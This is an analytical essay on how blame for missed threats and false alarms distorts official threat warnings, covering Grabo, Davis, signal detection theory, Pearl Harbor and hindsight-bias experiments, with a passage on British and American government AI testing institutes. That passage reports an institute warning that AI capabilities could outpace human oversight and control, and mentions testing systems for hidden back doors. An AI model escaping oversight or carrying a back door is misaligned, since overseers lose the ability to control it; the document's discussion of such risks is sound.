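# Blame and career incentives in official threat assessment, from intelligence warning to government AI testing

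## What official assessors do and the two ways they can be wrong

Governments employ assessors to judge how serious a danger is and to tell leaders in time to act. Intelligence analysts do this for military attack, terrorism and the spread of weapons. Since 2023, staff at a few government institutes have done similar work for artificial intelligence, testing new AI systems and reporting what those systems could do if people misused them or if nobody controlled them. Somebody else, usually a minister, a president or a military commander, decides what to do with an assessor's judgment.

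An assessor can fail to warn of a real danger or warn of one that never arrives. Superiors, legislators and the press punish both mistakes, but seldom equally. If an assessor expects a heavier penalty for one of them (a blame asymmetry), the safest report for the assessor may differ from the most accurate one, and the leader who reads it can't easily tell which it is.

### From the analyst's desk to the leader

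Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for thirty years, described the work in *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Analysts keep lists of things a foreign state would probably do before going to war, such as moving combat units or building up supplies. A sighting of any of these is an "indication", which suggests an attack without proving it. Analysts gather indications, often over months, and summarize them for their superiors. A committee drawn from several agencies may then try to agree on a common view, as the US Watch Committee did at least once a week from 1950 until 1975. Leaders receive the result through briefings, special memoranda and formal estimates. They rarely get a single decisive warning, but rather a series of reports of varying firmness, which is one reason people can argue for years afterwards about whether anyone warned them.

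Detail is lost at each step. Analysts short of time leave most of the fragments out of their summaries, and Grabo points out that agency chiefs form their views on far less information than the people at the desks. The chiefs therefore rely more on what they already believed. Disagreement tends to get lost too, because an analyst who contradicts recognised experts and the boss is under pressure to conform, and a majority view can hide a wide range of opinion. Grabo adds that there has probably never been a warning failure in which nobody was right, and that more often than not the minority was right. This is weaker evidence against the majority than it seems, because Grabo is looking back at failures, which are the cases where the prevailing view was wrong, and because somebody in a large agency will hold almost any view. To know whether leaders should listen to dissenters more, one would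 also need the cases where the dissenters were wrong, which leave little record.

The last step is for the leader to understand the warning. Grabo argues that a warning is useless if it exists only in an analyst's mind, and that the leader "must know that he has been warned" and must trust the source enough to act. Johnathan Proctor's *(Re)defining Warning* (2023), a study for the US National Intelligence University, builds this into a proposed definition of a warning as an explicit communication that aims to persuade a decision-maker or a close adviser. A worrying paragraph deep in a long report would not qualify. This definition puts much of the responsibility for a leader's inaction on the assessor.

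### Strategic and tactical warning

Tactical warning, in Grabo's usage, comes when an attack is under way, or so close that the forces are already moving or nobody can call them back. A report that a neighbour's tanks have started their engines is one example. Such warning is useful mainly to military commanders, and it leaves political leaders practically no time to decide anything. Strategic warning, such as a report that the neighbour has spent the spring stockpiling fuel near the border, comes early enough for leaders to take countermeasures and perhaps prevent the attack. Grabo holds that an intelligence service that gives no warning until the last minute has failed, even if that warning is correct.

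Other writers distinguish strategic from tactical warning differently. Jack Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, treats tactical warning as warning of a particular incident (when, where and how an enemy will strike) and strategic warning as notice that the level or character of a threat has changed enough for the government to rethink its readiness. By these definitions, a country can have good strategic warning without knowing the day or place of an attack. Proctor found more versions in the American literature. Some set fixed time ranges, such as six months to two years for strategic warning, and others depend on the scale of the threat or the seniority of the person who receives the warning. These differences contribute to disputes over whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 count as a strategic threat. They also let an organisation avoid an inconvenient task by placing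 it outside the official time range. Proctor prefers to treat "strategic" and "tactical" as relative terms rather than fixed categories.

Grabo's test of whether leaders still have time to act is the most useful for studying blame, because it shows why early warning is risky for the person who gives it. Earlier warnings have less evidence behind them. Davis writes that analysts who wait until a threat is imminent are usually too late, but those who predict a crisis without hard evidence may find that nobody believes them.

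### Four outcomes

There are four possible combinations of what the assessor did and what happened. The table shows them for a case in which a neighbouring state's army has gathered near the border in March.

| Outcome | Did the assessor warn? | Was the danger real? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Yes | Yes | Analysts warn of an invasion, and the army invades in May. |
| Miss (false negative) | No, or not adequately | Yes | Analysts call the gathering an exercise, and the army invades in May. |
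| False alarm (false positive) | Yes | No | Analysts warn of an invasion, and the army goes home in May. |
| Correct silence | No | No | Analysts call the gathering an exercise, and the army goes home in May. |

Real cases do not always fit the table neatly. A warning that comes too late, or is too vague to act on, counts as a miss even though the files contain something that resembles a warning. A hit can also look like a false alarm. Suppose the analysts warn, the government reinforces the border, and the neighbour decides not to attack. The army goes home in May, exactly as in a false alarm, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart. Grabo remarks that people can rarely prove that good forecasting averted a disaster, and that a non-event attracts no attention. A miss makes front-page news. Nobody appears to count the successes, either. Davis notes that neither the CIA's analysts nor their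 critics had a scorecard of successful warnings. People therefore cannot look up an intelligence service's record as they can a weather forecaster's, and its reputation depends heavily on the errors they happened to see.

The best-known American misses are Japan's surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941 and the al-Qaeda hijackings of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Grabo thinks the United States could have avoided the Pearl Harbor disaster by sending the reconnaissance forces it already had to search for the Japanese ships. The best-known false alarm is the October 2002 estimate by US intelligence agencies that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear weapons programme. Official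 inquiries followed all three failures.

### Why an error does not prove a distorted report

Threat inflation means reporting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, and threat deflation means reporting it as smaller. Both terms compare a report with the evidence available when the assessor wrote it, whereas the four outcomes compare a warning with what happened later. An honest report on uncertain evidence will sometimes turn out wrong, so a miss is not proof of deflation, nor is a false alarm proof of inflation.

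Suppose the evidence supports a one-in-five chance of attack. If an assessor reports one in five and leaders rightly treat that as a warning, on average four in every five such warnings will be false alarms, even though the assessor inflated none of them. A colleague who calls the attack almost certain on the same evidence has inflated the threat, but will probably get credit for a hit if the attack comes. An assessor can also miss a threat without underrating it, because a danger correctly rated at one in fifty may still occur. Davis passes on a senior official's remark that most potentially devastating threats are at first rated "unlikely".

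The warning threshold is the probability of danger, or the strength of evidence, at which an assessor issues a warning. An assessor who warns at a probability of one in five will raise more false alarms and miss fewer threats than one who waits for four in five, though both may be honest about the evidence.

In the winter of 1939–40, Hitler repeatedly postponed the attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute, while warnings of it kept reaching the intended victims. Some came from the deputy to Admiral Canaris, the head of German military intelligence. The deputy was passing information to the Dutch military attaché in Berlin. Grabo judges that these warnings were valid when issued. They looked false because Hitler changed the plan after the informant had reported it. When the attack came on 10 May 1940, the French and the Dutch had failed to alert their forces. This was an early example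 of warning fatigue, the declining response to warnings after earlier ones have proved false or come too often. Strict scoring would count the earlier warnings as false alarms, though it is hard to see what the people who sent them should have done differently.

The Iraqi invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 suggests what would count as evidence of deflation. For a year beforehand, CIA analysts had repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. According to Davis, Doug MacEachin, who later ran the agency's analytic directorate, found that this judgment depended on a single assumption, that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Analysts shared the assumption so widely that they rarely examined it, and they did not explain how much their conclusion depended on it. These failures are better evidence of deflation than the invasion itself, because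 analysts could be criticized for them even if Iraq had not invaded. They are not proof, however, since an unexamined assumption may still be reasonable. To settle the matter, one would have to ask how well the evidence available in 1990 supported it.

Even a correct charge that an assessor inflated or deflated a threat does not establish why. The cause may be fear of blame, ordinary error, or politicization, which means shaping an assessment to what leaders or their opponents want to hear.

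Language and hindsight both make it hard to compare a report with its evidence. Grabo cites studies in which words such as "probably", "could" and "we believe" conveyed quite different likelihoods even to people who had long discussed the same evidence together. Some officials tried to define such words numerically, with "probable" meaning 60 to 90 per cent, but met considerable resistance. Investigators looking back can read everything, including foreign newspapers that no one had translated at the time and reports that never reached the right desk. The analysts had only part of this material and should be judged on that part.

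### Blame from both sides

In a September 2002 paper for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center for Intelligence Analysis, Davis wrote that analysts who are too cautious about a threat "brook blame for failure to warn", while those who are too aggressive face criticism for "crying wolf". The paper appeared a year after the attacks on New York and Washington and a month before the Iraq estimate. It is best read as a candid insider's description. CIA funds supported its preparation, but it carries a disclaimer that the views are Davis's and not necessarily the agency's official position.

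Davis also explains why leaders resent false alarms. Their money, forces and attention are limited, so whatever they commit to a threat that never materialises is unavailable for one that does. Countermeasures are also often costly and unpopular, and leaders who have not yet focused on a danger are reluctant to take them.

Assessors may be blamed more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. Davis reviews five critiques from the 1990s of the CIA's warning work. One followed the failure to foresee the invasion of Kuwait, and two followed India's unexpected nuclear tests of May 1998. The fourth was a complaint that analysts were often years late in detecting dangerous weapons programmes, and the fifth was a call for a general rethinking of the analyst's role. None of them, as Davis describes them, arose from a false alarm. This is only suggestive, because Davis was writing about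 failures to warn and would naturally collect complaints about them.

### The government AI testers

In the United States, the official assessor of AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the AI Safety Institute. It is a division of the Commerce Department, though its staff now also report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On its website it commits to testing AI systems for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and foreign systems for hidden back doors, in coordination with the defence and intelligence agencies. Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025 and is now part of the Cabinet Office. It tests leading systems before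 and after release and informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments. Neither body can block a release on its own authority. The American body works through voluntary agreements with developers. AISI is not a regulator and also depends on voluntary cooperation, as the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

AISI has already given a warning of the classic kind. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who then asked the institute to publish the letter, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. AISI's staff wrote that "we believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, according to The Straits Times'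 *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The letter was explicit, went to the person with the power to act, and came before the event. But "we believe" and "could" are both on Grabo's list of phrases that different readers take to mean different probabilities. If the danger does not materialise, it will be hard to show whether the institute inflated it.

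## How blame changes the point at which an assessor warns

AISI's staff warned the prime minister while telling him that they were highly uncertain. That may have been reasonable, because a danger can deserve a warning without being likely. How likely it has to be depends on how much harm a missed threat and a false alarm would each do, and on whose harm counts. An assessor who reads the evidence correctly may still warn at too low or too high a probability if the blame for the two errors is out of proportion to the harm they do.

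### A rule for when to warn

Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss. For the army near the border, F is what the government spends on reinforcing the frontier against an invasion that never comes. M is the invasion damage that preparing after a good warning would have prevented.

The usual way to compare options, as Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, explain, is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. An assessor who warns will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of warning is (1 − p)F. An assessor who stays silent will be wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of pM. Warning is the cheaper course when

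(1 − p)F < pM.

Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the assessor should warn if

p > F/(F + M).

The right-hand side is the warning threshold. If both errors are equally bad, it is 50 per cent. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. Suppose the assessor in the second case puts the chance of invasion at 2 per cent. Counting a false alarm as a loss of 1, warning has an expected loss of 0.98 and silence an expected loss of 1.98. The assessor should therefore warn, even though 98 of every 100 such warnings will be false alarms.

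The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. Choosing that ratio means deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss, which evidence alone can't settle. The choice seems to belong to elected leaders, but they have reasons to avoid it. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, point out that few politicians want to admit to anything but zero tolerance for missing a radiological bomb attack on an American city. Zero tolerance treats a miss as infinitely worse than a false alarm and so sets the threshold at zero. An assessor who took it literally would always have to warn, however unlikely the threat. Tetlock and Mellers also cite an account in which Vice President Dick Cheney found even a 1 per cent chance of a miss intolerable in the case of Iraq's weapons. A 1 per cent threshold is right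 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which is doubtful for Iraq, where the response to the alarm was an invasion.

### Blame in place of social costs

Assessors who make an error face criticism and damage to their careers, rather than F or M themselves. Let f be the blame an assessor expects for a false alarm and m the blame expected for a miss. Each is the severity of the blame multiplied by the chance that somebody notices the error and traces it to that assessor. An assessor who cared only about blame would warn if p > f/(f + m).

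Few assessors care only about blame. Most also want to get the answer right, so their thresholds probably lie between the one that is best for the country and the one that is best for themselves. The formula shows which way blame moves the threshold and the furthest it could move it. The table keeps society's losses at 1 and 99 and varies the blame.

| Costs in the formula | False alarm | Miss | Warning threshold |
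|---|---|---|---|
| Society's costs | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Very heavy blame for misses | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| Four times as much blame for misses | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| The same, but only a tenth of misses surface in time | 1 | 0.4 | 71% |

An assessor who faces 1 unit of blame for a false alarm and 999 for a missed threat will warn of a danger that has a 0.2 per cent chance of being real. This is threat inflation, because a leader who hears the warning will assume that the chance has passed 1 per cent, the point at which countermeasures become worthwhile.

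With blame of 1 for a false alarm and 4 for a miss, the assessor keeps quiet about a danger with a one-in-ten chance of being real, although the country would want to know about much less likely dangers. This is threat deflation. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, hold that underpredicting a big event usually brings more blame than overpredicting it. They are probably right, but it does not follow that assessors will be alarmist. Blame pushes the assessor toward inflation if the blame ratio, m/f, is higher than the ratio of social harm, M/F, and toward deflation if it is lower. Here the social ratio is 99 to 1, so even a blame ratio of 50 to 1 would leave the threshold for warning at about 2 per cent, twice as high as it should be.

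Nobody has good measurements of either ratio for real threats, so we can only guess where they are likely to diverge. The harm from a miss has no obvious upper limit, but the career penalty for an official stops at losing the job. For the very largest dangers, the blame ratio may therefore be well below the social one, which would discourage officials from warning. A small but shocking attack could have the opposite effect, since public anger may far exceed the harm that a warning would have prevented.

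The chance that a miss is discovered can matter as much as the severity of the blame. Some dangers take years to cause damage, and by then the assessor has retired or moved to another post. If only a tenth of misses come to light during the assessor's tenure, blame of 4 shrinks to an expected 0.4, and the threshold rises from 20 per cent to 1/1.4, or about 71 per cent, so the assessor would stay silent about some dangers that are more likely than not to be real.

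False alarms can go unnoticed too, because an assessor who names no date can always say that the danger is still coming. If nine in ten false alarms also went unnoticed, the ratio would return to four to one and the threshold to 20 per cent. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) lists several reasons why outsiders struggle to judge intelligence work: agencies keep their sources secret, a prediction can change the events it describes, and the public often knows few of the details or has heard a distorted version.

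A warning that deters an invasion can also bring blame, because it looks like a false alarm. Suppose this happens to half of all warnings of real dangers, and critics blame the assessor each time. If the blame for a false alarm (f) stays at 1 and the blame for a missed danger (m) at 0.4, an assessor who is certain that the danger is real expects blame of 0.5 for warning and 0.4 for silence. Under these assumptions, the assessor expects less blame for silence however probable the danger is.

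### Skill and readiness to warn

So far we have assumed that the assessor knows p. In fact the assessor has to estimate it from evidence, and some real dangers produce much the same evidence as some harmless events. Signal detection theory, which grew out of military work on spotting aircraft by radar, separates an observer's ability to tell the two apart from the observer's readiness to warn. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) recommends using the theory to measure how well intelligence analysts perform.

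If analysts scored every gathering of troops near a border for how threatening it looked, exercises would mostly score low and preparations for invasion would mostly score higher. But some exercises look alarming and some armies hide their preparations well, so the scores would form two overlapping bell curves, one for harmless gatherings and one for real dangers. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely the scores spread), is called d-prime. It measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate real dangers from harmless gatherings. At a d-prime of zero, the curves coincide and the scores can't separate the two at all.

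The criterion is the score at which the analysts warn. A common measure of its position is beta, the likelihood of that exact score if the danger is real divided by its likelihood if the danger is not real. A higher beta means the analysts demand stronger evidence before they warn.

Suppose analysts assess 10,000 gatherings, of which 100 are real preparations for war, a base rate of 1 per cent. Harmless gatherings score 0 on average and dangerous ones score 1, so d-prime is 1. With a criterion of 0, the analysts issue warnings for about half of the 9,900 harmless gatherings, which makes 4,950 false alarms, and they catch about 84 of the 100 real dangers. If they raise the criterion to 2, false alarms fall to about 225, but hits fall to about 16. Beta rises from 0.6 to 4.5, while d-prime stays at 1 because the analysts are no better or worse at reading the evidence.

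McClelland's formula for d-prime confirms that the analysts' ability to tell threats from non-threats has not changed. It converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into standard deviations and subtracts the second from the first. At a criterion of 0, the hit rate of 84 per cent and the false-alarm rate of 50 per cent convert to 1 and 0, a difference of 1. At a criterion of 2, the rates of 16 and 2.3 per cent convert to −1 and −2, again a difference of 1. An outsider who looked only at misses or only at false alarms would wrongly think that the analysts' ability had changed, becoming much worse in the first case and better in the second.

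The next table adds the cost to society, still counting 1 for each false alarm and 99 for each miss.

| d-prime | Criterion | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 84 | 16 | 4,950 | 6,534 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 69 | 31 | 3,055 | 6,124 |
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 84 | 225 | 8,541 |
| 2 | 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 3,155 |

With a d-prime of 1, the best criterion for society is 0.5. At that score the two curves are equally high, so the probability of danger stays at the base rate of 1 per cent, which is society's threshold for warning. Better discrimination helps much more than any change in the criterion. With a d-prime of 2, the analysts can catch the same 84 dangers as before with fewer than a third of the false alarms.

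The thresholds from the blame table look extreme in this setting. An assessor who warns at 0.1 per cent would warn about roughly 9,550 of the 9,900 harmless gatherings. An assessor who waits for 20 per cent would need a score of about 3.7 and would catch roughly one real danger in 300. With either assessor, the country would lose nearly as much as it would if the assessor always warned or never did, which is a loss of 9,900 in both cases.

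Most warnings of rare dangers are false, even when the assessor is good, because the base rate is low. McClelland gives the example of a company that tests 1,000 employees for drugs, 2 per cent of whom are users. The test catches 95 per cent of users and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, which is far better than doctors do with mammograms. Because non-users far outnumber users, it still produces 19 hits and 49 false alarms, so an employee who tests positive has only a 28 per cent chance of being a user. Low base rates also make the percentage of correct calls a poor measure of an assessor. In the border example, somebody who never warned would be right 99 per cent of the time.

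These calculations simplify real warning problems by assuming curves of a particular shape and thousands of comparable cases. Nobody knows the d-prime of an intelligence service's strategic warning. Leaders usually see one failure at a time, and from a single miss they cannot tell whether the analysts read the evidence badly, set their criterion for warning too high or were unlucky.

### Accountability ping-pong

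Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle they call accountability ping-pong. When an agency misses a threat, critics attack it, often with hindsight. The agency responds in the easiest way, by lowering its threshold for warning. False alarms then multiply, and the agency gets a reputation for crying wolf. Different critics attack it for exaggerating, so it raises the threshold and eventually misses another threat.

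In the border example, the agency would be moving its criterion from 2 to 0 and back again, without its analysts getting any better at telling an exercise from an invasion. The first move brings 68 more hits and 4,725 more false alarms, so it looks like a successful reform only to someone who counts just the hits.

Tetlock and Mellers illustrate the possible loss of accuracy with curves that plot hit rates against false-alarm rates. Two equally skilled forecasters can be at different points on the same curve because one fears misses more and the other fears false alarms more. Criticism can move either of them along it. If both learned to read the evidence better, which Tetlock and Mellers hope to encourage by scoring forecasts openly, they would move to a higher curve and get more hits with fewer false alarms, even if they still disagreed about which error is worse. Tetlock and Mellers call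 these curves "purely speculative", apart from the diagonal line that represents guessing. Nobody knows how much accuracy agencies lose when criticism pushes them back and forth between the two errors, or how much they could improve before the remaining errors are due to the unpredictability of events.

The evidence for the psychological part of the argument is firmer. McClelland reports that in numerous experiments people changed their thresholds when misses became more or less serious relative to false alarms. People do not always change them enough, and *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* discusses several explanations, including that people may misjudge the base rate, the payoffs or how closely the targets resemble everything else.

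The evidence from national security consists mainly of sequences of events that suggest blame had an effect but do not prove it. McClelland points to the miss of 11 September 2001 and the false alarm over Iraq that soon followed. He also describes two incidents in the Persian Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark, whose crew had tracked the aircraft without judging it hostile, and 37 sailors died. In July 1988 the USS Vincennes, another American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 civilians aboard. McClelland thinks the first disaster probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to fire.

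Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. The attack on the Stark was evidence that aircraft in the Gulf were more dangerous than commanders had supposed. Even a captain who didn't care about blame should have raised the estimated base rate of attacks, and would then have fired on weaker evidence. The same applies to terrorism after 2001. An assessor who lowers the threshold after a miss may be responding sensibly to new information, reacting to criticism, or doing some of each, and the order of events doesn't show which.

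McClelland also suggests that different groups of analysts have learned opposite lessons. Terrorism analysts found that missing an attack brings far more blame than raising many false alarms, so they tend to overstate. Analysts who warn about weapons programmes remember the Iraq estimate and may hold back for fear of being accused of exaggerating again. He does not measure either tendency, but if he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether an intelligence service as a whole inflates or deflates threats.

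Tetlock and Mellers are perhaps too dismissive of changes in the threshold. A threshold in the wrong place does harm, and an outcry after a miss may move it in the right direction. In the border example, lowering the criterion from 2 to 0 overshoots the best point but still cuts the total cost from 8,541 to 6,534. Ping-pong is a problem because critics react to the latest error, which is a poor guide to where the threshold should be.

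An agency that expects criticism for both misses and false alarms can also word its estimates vaguely, which makes its errors harder to trace. Tetlock and Mellers invent a typical estimate in which North Korea will "quite likely" continue its present policy, although a change of leader raises the possibility of a sharp shift toward either confrontation or conciliation. Almost anything North Korea did next would fit. Vague wording reduces both f and m. If it reduces them in the same proportion, the threshold doesn't change, but the assessor can expect less blame whatever happens. Vagueness is therefore attractive whether an assessor is more afraid of misses or of false alarms, but the leader learns less from the estimate.

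### What forecasting records show

Researchers have found both underconfidence and overconfidence in government officials' judgments. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts by 15 Canadian intelligence analysts against events. The analysts put 94 per cent of the forecasts on the correct side of 50 per cent, and their main fault was underconfidence, since their probabilities were closer to 50 per cent than their accuracy warranted. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found underconfidence again in 2,013 forecasts. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, found overconfidence in 63,130 judgments by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they rated 90 per cent likely were true only about 58 per cent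 of the time. The officials were also prone to false positives. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 per cent, but over 280 questions they came to 110.

Neither result isolates the effect of blame. Mandel and Barnes suggest that the Canadians were cautious because they had to defend their forecasts to sceptical managers and clients, but they had no comparison group of analysts who faced less scrutiny. They gave a simpler explanation in the magazine Policy Options, that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. Underconfidence also makes unlikely dangers look more likely than they are and likely dangers look less likely, so it is not a general bias against warning. The Canadians' average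 forecast almost exactly matched how often the events occurred.

Friedman's officials answered a short survey with no evident risk to their careers. Members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were about as overconfident, so fear of blame does not seem necessary to produce the bias. The bias is not clearly toward alarm either. The officials tended to believe whatever statement the survey presented, so a question about the chances that a foreign laboratory is harmless might have made them too reassuring. Friedman suggests that the two studies may be compatible if officials are instinctively overconfident and their organisations correct for it, sometimes too much. Measuring how much of that correction comes from blame would require giving comparable analysts the same evidence and varying only the penalties for being wrong.

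## Blame for missed attacks and the push toward alarm

No government is known to have run such an experiment on its own analysts, so the best evidence is what happened after famous misses. In accountability ping-pong, a miss brings blame, and assessors then warn on weaker evidence. An inquiry usually comes after the disaster and before the blame. Its members read the old evidence knowing how things turned out, so the danger looks easier to foresee than it was. Psychologists have tested this hindsight effect with some success. It is much harder to show that blame, rather than new information, changed later warnings.

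### Pearl Harbor

President Roosevelt relieved the commanders in Hawaii on the day the board of inquiry first met, according to Time's *The U.S. at War*. Admiral Husband Kimmel led the Pacific Fleet, and Lieutenant General Walter Short led the Army's forces in Hawaii. The board soon accused them of "dereliction of duty". Both men received hate mail and death threats, went back to their permanent two-star ranks and retired within three months. The government never charged them, and nobody acted on Kimmel's request for a court martial to clear his name. They are apparently the only two officers of the war who did not eventually retire at the highest rank they had held, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Pearl Harbor* (2021).

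Later investigators were kinder, writing of "errors of judgment" instead of dereliction, and in 1946 a congressional committee also blamed senior officials in Washington. Kimmel and Short still bore most of the blame, according to a history by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency. According to a 1999 speech in the Congressional Record, the Senate later voted in favour of restoring their ranks, which the Pentagon opposed.

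Hindsight explains only part of this blame. Edwin Dorn, an under secretary of defense, reviewed the case in the Department of Defense's *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (1995). Washington had sent both commanders a war warning on 27 November 1941, but it named the Philippines, the Thai peninsula and Borneo as likely targets. Washington also failed to pass on a decoded message ordering Japanese agents in Hawaii to report exactly where the ships lay. But Kimmel had known since 2 December that American intelligence had lost track of several Japanese aircraft carriers, and he did not tell Short. Dorn concluded that the two men knew enough to justify a higher state of alert, which might have reduced the losses even if it had not prevented the attack. He at least judged them by the right standard, what they knew and could have done beforehand.

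Dorn also explains that the commanders took the blame, rather than their intelligence officers, because a commander is accountable for everything a unit does or fails to do. Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, kept his post under the next commander. So Pearl Harbor shows how harshly a government may punish people for missing an attack, but the people punished in this case were not threat assessors.

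The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made the best-known case for leniency in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She distinguished "signals", the clues that pointed to the attack, from "noise", the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. Signals are easy to pick out after an attack, but beforehand each has several possible meanings. For instance, the commanders in Hawaii were not alarmed to hear that Japanese officials in Honolulu were burning their codes, because they had heard the same thing earlier in the year and nothing had followed. Moretti's student essay *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks* gives this example, along with a rival view from the political scientist Erik Dahl, who thinks surprise attacks succeed because analysts have too little precise information, rather than too much of the wrong kind. Northridge argues in *Pearl Harbor*, an essay in the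 CIA's journal, that the main cause was a faulty stereotype of the Japanese.

Who deserves blame depends on which explanation is right. If noise hid the signals, almost anyone might have missed them. If precise information was lacking, those who collect intelligence may be at fault. If prejudice about what Japan could do misled the assessors, an inquiry could fairly criticize them for it.

Historians have suggested that Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the Army on the American West Coast, was afraid of being blamed and dismissed as General Short had been. In February 1942 he recommended that the government remove people of Japanese descent from the area. He argued that the absence of sabotage so far was a sign that sabotage was coming. By that reasoning, no evidence could have counted against the threat. The government went on to confine about 120,000 people, most of them American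 citizens. Fear of blame can hardly be the whole explanation, since racial prejudice was widespread and West Coast politicians were also demanding removal.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgment

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book strongly influenced him. His experiments, first published in 1975 and reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), tested whether people can set aside what they know about an outcome. Students read a 150-word description of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and judged how probable each of four outcomes had been. One group did not learn what happened. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, which was false for three of the groups.

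Students who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8 per cent chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2 per cent. Reading that the Gurkhas had won likewise raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3 to 38.4 per cent. Across several events, students who read that an outcome had occurred rated it as more probable than uninformed students did in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The reported outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed that the British had won considered the British officers' habit of learning caution "only after sharp reverses" much more important than did those who believed that the British had lost.

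Fischhoff then told 80 other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome. Knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. Another 94 students guessed how uninformed students had answered, which is close to what members of an inquiry do when they ask what an analyst should have seen. Knowing the outcome raised their guesses by 8.7 points.

FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's paper and two failures. The successful one tested 890 people and found a fairly large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 Brazilians and found an effect of only 0.12 when all the comparisons were pooled. The other failure is a 2024 work whose main finding is worded almost identically, so the two may describe the same experiment.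 Many researchers have found hindsight bias with other methods, so it would be rash to discard it, but its size seems to vary a good deal.

In Fischhoff's data, hindsight made surprises look more likely but not inevitable. Students who were not told what had happened gave one outcome a 6.3 per cent chance, while those who believed it had happened gave it 12.3 per cent. Where a small probability is enough to justify a precaution, that near doubling may make a reasonable decision not to take it look negligent.

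Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with 76 Stanford undergraduates. The students listened to a recording about whether the city of Duluth should pay someone to operate a drawbridge through the winter in case of floods. They were told to favour the precaution if the expected damage exceeded its cost, the same reasoning that sets the warning threshold. One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing, and 24 per cent thought the city should hire an operator. Other students heard it as a trial after a flood, and 56.9 per cent thought the city should have hired one, according to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023). In one version of the trial, the judge warned about hindsight and asked the students to imagine other ways things might have gone, but this made no significant difference.

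Even an inquiry that gets the probabilities right may judge a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, called this outcome bias. They told 20 undergraduates about a man with heart disease whose physician decided to perform a bypass operation. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life if it succeeded, but it killed 8 per cent of patients. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students rated the decision 0.85 if the patient lived and −0.05 if he died. Across seven pairs of medical cases that differed only in the result, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average.

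That sample was tiny, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people and found a larger effect (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The effect appeared even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes sensible. Baron and Hershey point out that if nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Intelligence agencies keep their files secret, so the public can reasonably suspect a mistake after an attack. An inquiry with access to the files has less reason to judge by the outcome, because it can see what the agency knew.

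The push toward alarm comes mainly from which decisions people choose to examine. An attack brings an inquiry, whereas few people investigate an ordinary false alarm, and fewer still investigate a correct decision to stay silent. Neither bias favours alarm in itself. In Fischhoff's experiments, any outcome looked more likely once people believed it had happened, so the absence of danger should also look obvious after a false alarm.

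### The Rumsfeld Commission

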